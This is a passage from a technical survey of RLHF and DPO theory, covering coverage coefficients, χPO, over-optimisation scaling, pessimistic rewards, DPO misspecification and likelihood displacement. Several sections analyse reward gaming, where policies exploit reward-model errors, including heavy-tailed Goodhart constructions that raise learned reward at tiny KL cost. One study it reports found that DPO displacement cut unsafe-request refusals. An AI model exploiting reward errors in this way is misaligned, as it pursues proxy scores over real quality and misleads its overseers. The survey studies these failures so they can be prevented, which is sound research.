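The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the fact that C^π is the average of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except one response, which has probability 0.001 under π_ref and is scored one point too high. Then ε is 0.032. For a policy that always writes this response, the bound is 1, which is exactly the error. For a policy with C^π = 2, the bound is 0.045.

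Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons needed to do nearly as well as some policy π* depends only on how well the data cover π*, whereas under an all-policy guarantee it depends on the worst-covered policy that training could have produced. If π* has a coverage coefficient of 2 and the worst-covered policy has one of 1,000, the all-policy bound requires 500 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Huang and colleagues note that existing analyses establish only all-policy guarantees for DPO and two-stage RLHF.

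### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to one response that π_ref generates with probability 0.001. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies the response's weight by about 22,000, so the optimal policy generates it with probability 22.0/(22.0 + 0.999), or about 96%.

The KL penalty allows this because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy that always writes the response has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, so at β = 0.1 its penalty is 0.69, less than the 1 it gains in learned reward. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the penalty would only double, while the bound on the reward error, ε·√C^π, would grow 32-fold for the same ε. Raising β to 0.5 would reduce the response's probability to 0.7%, but it would also weaken the effect of accurate rewards, since a response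 that really is 0.1 better than another would gain only 22% in relative odds.

The mismatch can be far larger when reward errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the learned reward has such a tail under π_ref, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Consider a policy that copies π_ref, except that it draws one response in 100,000 from those with a learned reward above a million. This adds about 10 or more to the average learned reward. The selected responses have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under π_ref, but the divergence is only 0.0003 because the large log-ratio applies so rarely. True quality hardly changes, because nearly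 all responses are the same as before.

With an exponential tail, the same construction would have a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises average true quality without limit. They acknowledge that independence is doubtful in practice. For example, a reward model that overvalues length makes errors that depend on the response.

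Their measurements offer limited reassurance. Rewards from two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed on sampled text. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from a Llama chat model and gain only about 0.03 in learned reward. These results may not hold for other models, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

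The coverage coefficient C^π is about 100 million in the heavy-tailed example, so it shows the problem that KL does not. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in average learned reward over π_ref is at most √(C^π − 1) times the reward's standard deviation under π_ref. Penalising a large C^π therefore limits the gain even for a heavy-tailed reward, as long as the reward's variance is finite.

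### Over-optimisation in experiments

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need a measure of true quality. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained other reward models on its preferences. As optimisation increased, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. Researchers later found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) summarises 2024 experiments in which performance declined after a certain point with DPO, IPO and a third offline method. The decline was often clearer in smaller models, and penalising length did not prevent it.

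Those early measurements left open how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

In one model, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of N draws is about s·√(2 log N) above average, and selecting it takes a divergence of about log N, so a divergence of K allows a gain of about s·√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the rewards of all others are unknown, so the gain is at most about s·√(2 log(2M)) however one uses the data. Once K exceeds roughly log M, a larger divergence brings no further benefit and risks exploiting errors.

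Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √log M curve fit significantly better than the log M curve only for the larger reward models.

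Data therefore have sharply diminishing returns in this setting. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. However, the theory's assumption of independent rewards rules out any generalisation between responses, and each training prompt in the experiment had 300 comparisons, whereas most preference datasets have one per prompt. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find the best amount of optimisation, which a developer with only a fixed dataset cannot determine.

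### Pessimism

Pessimism is a standard remedy for missing data in offline reinforcement learning. The developer judges each policy by a low estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the data, rather than by the best estimate. This lowers the estimate much more for policies that rely on rare responses than for those that rely on well-covered ones, because the data constrain the rewards of rare responses less tightly.

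Choosing a policy by its worst-case reward is practical when rewards are linear in known features. The comparisons then confine the feature weights to an ellipsoid around the best fit, and the developer chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that ellipsoid. Huang and colleagues describe a 2023 method of this kind by Zhu and colleagues, which has a single-policy guarantee. No comparably simple region describes the uncertainty of a large network, and searching over every network that fits the data is impractical.

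A cheaper approach is to represent the uncertainty with a distribution of rewards, for instance by training several reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the pessimistic reward

r̃(x, y) = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible rewards of the response. If two equally credible models score a response 0 and 1, the result is 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. It approaches the mean of 0.5 when β is large and the worst case of 0 when β is small. For small disagreements it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. These cases correspond to three rules that developers already used for combining reward models. But the formula is only as good as the distribution, and if all the models make the same mistake, their agreement hides it.

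Another option is to train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Several researchers have tried to build pessimism into DPO by adding a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's responses. The derivation starts from a game in which the policy maximises its KL-regularised reward while an adversary picks the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well. If the maximisation and minimisation can be swapped, one can find the adversary's reward first and then use the policy that is optimal for it. Substituting the closed form of that policy gives the DPO loss plus the supervised term.

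The order can be swapped if the set of candidate rewards is convex, so that it contains the average of any two of its members. The set of rewards that neural networks of a fixed size can represent is generally not convex. Huang and colleagues show with a small example that the method can fail when the set is not convex.

Suppose π_ref writes response A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and D otherwise. A is worth 1/2 and D is worth 0. There are only two candidate rewards, one that gives B a value of 1 and C a value of 0, and one that reverses them. For large n, the chance that neither B nor C appears in the data is about 14%, and both candidates then fit equally well. A pessimist would choose A, which is worth 1/2 in either case.

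DPO with the supervised term must instead return the optimal policy for one of the two candidates. The supervised term cannot distinguish between these policies, because they differ only in swapping B and C, which are equally common under π_ref. If B is the good response but the method returns the policy that favours C, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05 that policy produces C 96% of the time. The probability of A, which the data cover well, falls from 50% to 4%.

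If the candidates had included the average of the two rewards, with B and C both worth 1/2, the supervised term would have favoured it. The optimal policy for this average reward writes A 99.8% of the time. A convex set of candidates would always include such averages. The example does not show how often real networks fail in this way, since a large network may approximate these averages well.

### Penalising coverage directly

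Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the χ²-divergence,

D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

Expanding the square gives ½·(C^π − 2 + 1), so

C^π = 1 + 2·D_χ²(π‖π_ref).

Penalising the χ²-divergence is therefore the same as penalising poor coverage, which is what limits the transfer of reward errors from π_ref to π.

To avoid training a separate reward model, they need to express the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does. Let z = π(y)/π_ref(y). For a penalty of the form β·E_ref[f(z)], the optimal policy satisfies

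r(y) = β·f'(z) + a constant,

as long as it gives every response some probability. The χ² penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)², so f'(z) = z − 1. Solving for z gives a straight line in r, which becomes negative when the reward is low enough. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the optimal policy sets them to zero, and the formula no longer recovers those responses' rewards.

Adding a KL penalty solves this problem. Its term z·log z has derivative log z + 1, so the sum of the two derivatives is the link function

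φ(z) = z + log z.

As z approaches 0, log z goes to minus infinity, so every finite reward corresponds to a positive probability. The log term can have any positive weight up to 1 without affecting the guarantee, because it is needed only to make this correspondence possible.

Putting φ into DPO's loss in place of the logarithm gives χ²-Preference Optimization, or χPO:

L_χPO(π) = −E[log σ(clip(β·φ(z_w) − β·φ(z_l)))],

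where z_w and z_l are the probability ratios of the winner and loser. Clipping keeps the reward gap between −2R_max and 2R_max, where true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Apart from clipping, χPO differs from DPO only by the added terms z_w and z_l.

The new link function limits how much the optimal policy can favour any response. The ratios average 1 under π_ref, so at least one is no greater than 1 and has φ(z) ≤ 1. Rewards differ by at most R_max, so every other response has φ(z) ≤ 1 + R_max/β. For z ≥ 1, φ(z) is at least z, which gives

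π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

Under the KL penalty, the ratio can be as large as about exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 under the mixed penalty and about 22,000 under KL alone. In the earlier example, where a response with probability 0.001 mistakenly gets a reward of 1, the mixed penalty raises its probability to 0.9%, compared with 96% under KL alone. The same limit applies when the high reward is correct, so pessimism also restricts how much the probability of rare, excellent responses can rise.

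A larger β would also keep the KL policy closer to π_ref, so comparing the methods at equal β is not enough. In the example with B and C, DPO at β = 0.14 produces A 94% of the time despite the mistaken reward. Huang and colleagues therefore make half the prompts a second kind, on which π_ref produces a slightly better response half the time. With n = 1,000, that response has a reward of 0.05 and all others have a reward of 0. The KL policy needs a small β to exploit this small advantage, but a larger one to avoid C on the other prompts.

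With the best single β for each method, the KL policy's average reward is 0.025 below what a policy would get by always writing the two common good responses, and the χPO policy's is 0.007 below. If the number of comparisons rises to a million and the small advantage falls to 0.025, as the construction requires, the shortfalls are 0.006 and 0.00003. The KL policy's shortfall in this construction shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

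Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that such examples require fitting the data to change the score of a response that never appears in it. Gradient-based training would not change that score if every response had its own parameter. But language models share parameters across texts, so training does change their scores for unseen responses.

### The guarantee

Let J(π) be the true average reward of π, and let π̂ be the policy that χPO produces. The main theorem of Huang and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, every policy π* satisfies

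J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε·√C^π* + β·C^π* + ε²/β,

where ε = V·exp(2R_max)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V bounds the reward gaps they imply. The theorem assumes that π_ref generated both responses in every pair and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R_max. It also assumes realisability, meaning that the candidates include the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty.

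The proof starts from the fact that maximum likelihood makes the implied reward gaps accurate on average under π_ref, with an error of about ε. χPO's policy is also optimal for its own implied reward under the mixed penalty, so its penalised learned reward is at least as high as that of π*. Two things can then go wrong. The penalty may undervalue π*, which costs about β·C^π*. Or the implied reward may overvalue π̂, by up to about ε·√C^π̂. But the penalty also subtracts ½β·C^π̂, apart from a constant, and

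ε·√C − ½β·C ≤ ε²/(2β)

for every value of C. The loss from over-optimisation therefore stays bounded even if π̂ itself has poor coverage. A KL penalty lacks this property because it can grow much more slowly than √C.

The factor exp(2R_max) makes the bound very loose when preferences are strong. It is 7.4 when R_max = 1. If the best response beats the worst 99% of the time, R_max is 4.6 and the factor is about 9,900. Since ε falls only with the square root of n, the number of comparisons needed to reach a given bound grows with the square of this factor, which is about 98 million in this case. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley-Terry model, under which even a large change in reward barely affects a preference that is already near certain.

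Later theory reaches similar conclusions when the aim is to maximise the KL-regularised reward rather than the reward alone. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that known methods without pessimism need either coverage of all policies or a number of comparisons that can grow exponentially with 1/β. With pessimism, coverage of the target policy is enough, and the growth is only polynomial. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites upper and lower bounds on the error that both shrink as 1/(βn) but do not fully match, because they use different measures of coverage.

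### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries with χPO and with DPO. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
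| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.05 and one epoch, a standard setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO degrades less than DPO with longer training and a smaller β. It can still over-optimise, as its win rate also fell after four epochs at β = 0.05. χPO also stayed much closer to π_ref at the same β, so part of the contrast comes from stronger regularisation.

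Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods independently on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a gold reward model for summaries. At β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that resisted over-optimisation. DPO with a supervised loss did not, as the theory suggests. The methods that failed performed best after training on only 30% to 40% of the data.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose weighting each pair's DPO loss by the product of its two responses' probability ratios, π/π_ref, capped to prevent extreme weights. If the policy moves away from the recorded responses, their weights fall and training on them nearly stops. The weighting works much like early stopping but needs no separate evaluation data. It adds no information about responses missing from the dataset. The table compares the methods on dialogue and chat tests at β = 0.05.

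| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

χPO did best on AlpacaEval but worse than plain DPO on the other two tests. At ordinary settings, then, protection against poor coverage does not reliably produce better responses.

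### Data from another model

χPO's guarantee requires that π_ref generated the recorded responses, but developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses. The relevant coverage is then E_π[π/μ], while χPO still penalises π/π_ref. Suppose π_ref writes a response a third of the time but μ writes it with probability 0.001. For a policy that always writes it, the coefficient is 3 relative to π_ref and 1,000 relative to μ. The penalty treats the response as familiar although the data contain almost nothing about it.

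Rashidinejad and Tian prove that preference training can fail in two ways when a response appears rarely in the data. In the first, a poor response appears once and wins its comparison by luck, so training promotes it. In their example with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, DPO and IPO at any β, and χPO at β up to 1/3, lose more than 0.15 in true reward with probability at least 10%. In the second, a good response to which π_ref already gives high probability appears rarely and loses by luck, so training makes a good model worse. Adding a supervised loss to DPO does not prevent the second failure.

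POWER-DL handles the two problems separately. It uses a pessimistic objective to train a policy that can compete with the best policy covered by the data, even if that policy is far from π_ref. It also adjusts the preference labels during training so that unreliable pairs have less and less influence, which preserves more of the initial model's behaviour. In the paper's experiments, it outperformed DPO by up to 13.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. The developer still has to decide how far to trust the initial model when the data are thin, because a response that loses a rare comparison may have been unlucky or may have a real defect.

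### Choosing β without knowing coverage

The best β in χPO's guarantee is proportional to ε/√C^π*, where C^π* measures how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. That policy is unknown, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose the best β from the data. Setting β = ε removes the need to know C^π* but weakens the bound. If C^π* is 100, the bound's three terms add up to 30ε with the ideal β and 111ε with β = ε. Trying several values and comparing the resulting policies would require either new judgments, which offline alignment rules out, or a reward model, whose errors may lead to the wrong choice.

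Pessimism also does not correct errors that persist with perfect coverage. If no score fits the preferences, or the candidate policies exclude the one that the theorem requires, more data of the same kind will not restore the guarantee. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to corrupted labels and to labels altered to protect annotators' privacy, but the assumptions can also fail in other ways. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences, so one cannot drop the Bradley-Terry model and keep the same protection.

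## What changes when the policy is fitted without a reward model

DPO drops the reward model but still aims at the policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward under a KL penalty. It has the same optimum as two-stage RLHF when the policy can take any form. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot set each response's probability separately. The two optima can therefore differ even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

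### When the policy cannot express the reward

Every policy implies a reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so a limited set of policies can imply only a limited set of rewards. If the true reward is in that set, DPO finds it given enough data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens when it is not. DPO then chooses the policy that minimises

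Σ n(y, y')·KL(true preference ‖ preference implied by the policy),

where n(y, y') is the number of times annotators compared the pair. A reward model makes the same kind of compromise when no set of scores fits people's preferences. Here a perfect set of scores exists, but the policy cannot represent it.

The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a reference policy that writes each a third of the time. The policy has one parameter, θ, and writes A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Up to a constant, its implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. If annotators compare almost nothing but B with C, DPO sets −βθ = 1, because B's true reward is one point higher than C's. This requires a negative θ, which also makes A, the best response, less likely than C.

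The table gives the optimal policies at β = 1.

| Method | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO favours B over A once annotators compare B with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Independent draws from this reference policy would produce all pairs equally often, so the reversal occurs only if pairs are chosen selectively. Even when all pairs are equally common, DPO does worse than RLHF.

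Two-stage RLHF avoids the reversal because it learns the reward separately and then looks for the best policy in the class. If the reward is right, the average reward cannot fall below the reference policy's. For large β, where the policy barely moves, Gopalan and colleagues derive the solution

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β)·F⁻¹·E_ref[r(y)·∇log π_ref(y)].

Here θ₀ is the reference policy's parameters and ∇ is the slope with respect to them. The Fisher information F measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in the parameters. Reinforcement learning researchers call this update a natural policy gradient step. In the example, the slopes are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the average of reward times slope is (3 − 2)/3. F is 2/3, which gives θ* ≈ 1/(2β). C's reward drops out because a small change in θ leaves C's probability unchanged. DPO, by contrast, moves θ in response to the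 gap between B and C.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a free number δ(y) to the implied reward of each recorded response. It requires E_ref[δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y)] = 0, so that δ can account only for the parts of the reward that do not affect the RLHF solution. In the example, this constraint makes δ equal for A and B. θ alone must then account for the reward gap between A and B, which gives θ = 1/(2β), and δ accounts for the rest of the gap between B and C. θ no longer depends on how often annotators compared each pair, provided that the comparisons link all three responses.

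The AuxDPO fix is accurate only when β is large relative to the rewards. At β = 10, it sets θ to 0.050, close to the exact RLHF value of 0.053. At β = 1, it sets θ to 0.5, about half the exact value. Developers often use a β of 0.1 or less, where this theory does not guarantee accuracy.

AuxDPO nevertheless did well in experiments with practical settings. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on part of MMLU-Pro, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO, 47.2% with IPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These results do not establish that misspecification caused DPO's shortfall, because AuxDPO's extra numbers could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

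### Both responses can lose probability

DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves. Suppose π_ref assigns each of two responses a probability of 20%. If training lowers the winner to 10% and the loser to 1%, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58, and the combined probability of all other responses rises by 29 percentage points.

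A higher ratio also does not guarantee that the policy ranks the pair correctly. Suppose π_ref makes the winner e^50 times less likely than the loser, which can easily happen when the winner is fifty words longer. At β = 0.1, DPO reverses their order only once the loss on that pair falls below 0.007. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's order. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested gave the preferred response the higher probability less than 60% of the time. Length explains some of this, but four models still ranked only 53% to 54% of pairs correctly on one dataset after adjustment for length. Low ranking accuracy need not mean poor responses, because accuracy and win rate rose together only while the model stayed close to π_ref, and moved in opposite directions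 further away.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the lost probability goes. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of preferred responses falls along with the training loss. In their simplest experiment, a model outputs one word to indicate whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

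| Model | Training preference | Preferred word, before | Preferred word, lowest | Gaining words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% | 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% | 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% | 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% | 3% | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went mostly to other spellings of Yes, which is harmless. The effect also appeared without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO. It therefore does not require long responses, initial fine-tuning, or conflicts between prompts.

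This happens because the model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector and a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way.

Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for No, (−1, 0) for Never and (1, 2) for Yes. Subtracting Never from No cancels the negative meaning they share and leaves (0, 1). Moving the hidden vector one unit in that direction raises No's score by 1, Never's by 0 and Yes's by 2. If the model starts at 85% No, 10% Yes and 5% Never, moving three units changes the probabilities to 30% No, 70% Yes and 0.1% Never. The loss has fallen because No is now about 340 times as likely as Never, up from 17.

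Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, for longer responses. It equals H₊·H₋ − H₊·H₊, where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 response pairs, with scores differing between groups. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the effect.

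Razin and colleagues found that displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers per request, marked refusals as preferable, and trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on unseen requests. The models had written the training responses themselves, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented it, and raised refusals more than adding a supervised loss did.

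Displacement can also be desirable. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second. (The original reverses these weights, which would make the third response the worst.) The data compare only the first two responses, but if the policy is linear in the features, this comparison can show that the third is best. Starting from equal probabilities, the optimal policy at β = 10 gives the three responses probabilities of 20%, 31% and 49%, so both recorded responses lose probability to a better one. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features in a simulation, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but with no information about which of them were good.

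Similar responses tend to move together in language models too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a preferred response also raised the probability of its paraphrases. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical weakness of direct methods, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for penalties other than KL that would prevent it.

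### Coverage and the advantage of fresh samples

Methods that sample from the current policy often outperform offline DPO, even when both use the same human data. Song and colleagues attribute this to coverage. They prove that unless π_ref covers every policy that training could produce, DPO can fail badly even if its implied reward is nearly correct on average over π_ref's responses. RLHF only needs π_ref to cover policies within a certain divergence of it.

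RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. Above that limit, the unchanged reference policy would score higher on the objective. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which still allows very large probability ratios.

To test the idea, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and estimated it from new samples of the current policy. Their method, HyPO, is a hybrid because it uses both a fixed set of comparisons (offline) and these new samples (online). They compared it with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation task.

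| Model | Method | Win rate | Divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The new samples were unlabelled, so the improvement cannot come from more preference data or a reward model's scores. But HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may also generalise better.

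Good coverage is not enough to make DPO work. In the example with A, B and C, no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as π_ref does, yet DPO can still favour the wrong response. Song and colleagues' proof that full coverage is sufficient assumes that the implied reward is accurate on π_ref's responses. The restricted policy cannot meet that condition, so the example does not contradict the proof.

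### Rewards that are simpler than policies

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optima, whatever the data cover, if reward models and policies can express exactly the same rewards and the ideal policies are available. A reward model also cannot add information to the comparisons it learned from. In theory, then, training a reward model first should bring no benefit.

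In their experiment on TL;DR, online DPO nevertheless clearly outperformed offline DPO. Offline DPO trained on the recorded human comparisons. For online DPO, the current policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the summaries that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained on the same human comparisons. Both versions of DPO used the same loss and settings.

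| Training | Win rate, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second round of offline DPO brought the smaller model to only 52.2%. The advantage therefore does not come from a different loss, more human data or extra training steps. Swamy and colleagues also report evidence against five other explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation, but accept that these factors may still contribute.

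They propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple reward from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search a much larger set of policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

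If the hypothesis is right, online training's advantage should vanish when judging a response is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while more offline DPO raised it to 0.358. Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. With two-word summaries, a policy has fewer unfamiliar responses to drift towards, so coverage would also matter less. In the overlap test, the reward model could not see the human summary, so it may have estimated overlap poorly.

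### Which model is too weak

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that neither training with a reward model nor fitting the policy directly is better in general. With unlimited data, which does better depends on what the reward model and the policy can express.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Result |
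|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, with the same limits | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, with different limits | Either can win |

Gopalan and colleagues' example falls in the second row. Online DPO cannot always close the gap there, so new samples do not make up for a policy class that is too narrow. In the third row, DPO does better because it learns directly from the comparisons instead of through the weak reward model.

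With limited data, RLHF can do better than fitting the policy directly, even when the reward model and the policy model are both adequate. In Shi and colleagues' construction, a response has two tokens, and its reward depends on the first token through only k of d features. A reward model scores the finished response, so fitting one can take advantage of this simplicity. A policy must choose the first token before the second, so the first token's probability must reflect the value of every possible continuation. That probability therefore depends on π_ref as well as the simple reward, which can make all d features matter.

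With n comparisons, a practical method that favours few features keeps the reward model's error to at most order √(k log d/n). DPO's error is at least of order d/n. Because d/n falls faster as n grows, these bounds show that the reward model has the smaller error only when data is limited. If d = 10,000 and k = 10, the bounds show this up to about 1.1 million comparisons, ignoring constants. A slower method that searches directly for the k features reduces the reward model's error to order k log d/n, which is lower than DPO's bound at every n.

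Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, with another model supplying the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy, but worse with the weak reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model also learned preferences more efficiently than DPO's implied reward. These models are small by current standards, and freezing layers may not reproduce the limits of a large model. *Beyond RLHF* reaches a similar conclusion from the error bounds in its distribution-learning account, but those are only upper bounds.

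### A fair benchmark for offline losses

Since offline methods cannot always reach the RLHF optimum, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, define a target that suits the loss. DPO, IPO and many related methods apply some loss function ℓ to the winner's lead, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to a base policy. If a share p of annotators prefer y to y', the ideal lead v of y over y' minimises

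p·ℓ(v) + (1 − p)·ℓ(−v).

For DPO, v is log(p/(1 − p))/β, and for IPO it is (p − 1/2)/β. The benchmark is a policy that has the ideal lead for every pair. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and π_ref is the base policy, DPO's benchmark is the usual RLHF optimum.

DPO and IPO each have a benchmark that exists only if the preferences fit a particular pattern, and the pattern differs between the two losses. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, and A beats C 90% of the time. DPO's ideal lead for A over C then equals the sum of its ideal leads for A over B and B over C. IPO's ideal leads do not add up this way, because 0.25 + 0.25 is not 0.40. With win rates of 60%, 60% and 70%, the leads add up for IPO but not for DPO. Agarwal and colleagues also give a version of their result for a benchmark that fits only approximately.

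Their theorem bounds the divergence between the benchmark and the trained policy. The bound is tighter when the training loss is close to its minimum, the data cover the benchmark's responses well, and the loss curves sharply around its minimum. The data need to cover only the benchmark's responses, which looks milder than Song and colleagues' condition for DPO. But the theorem also assumes that every policy's log-probabilities stay within fixed limits, which excludes the extreme policies in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

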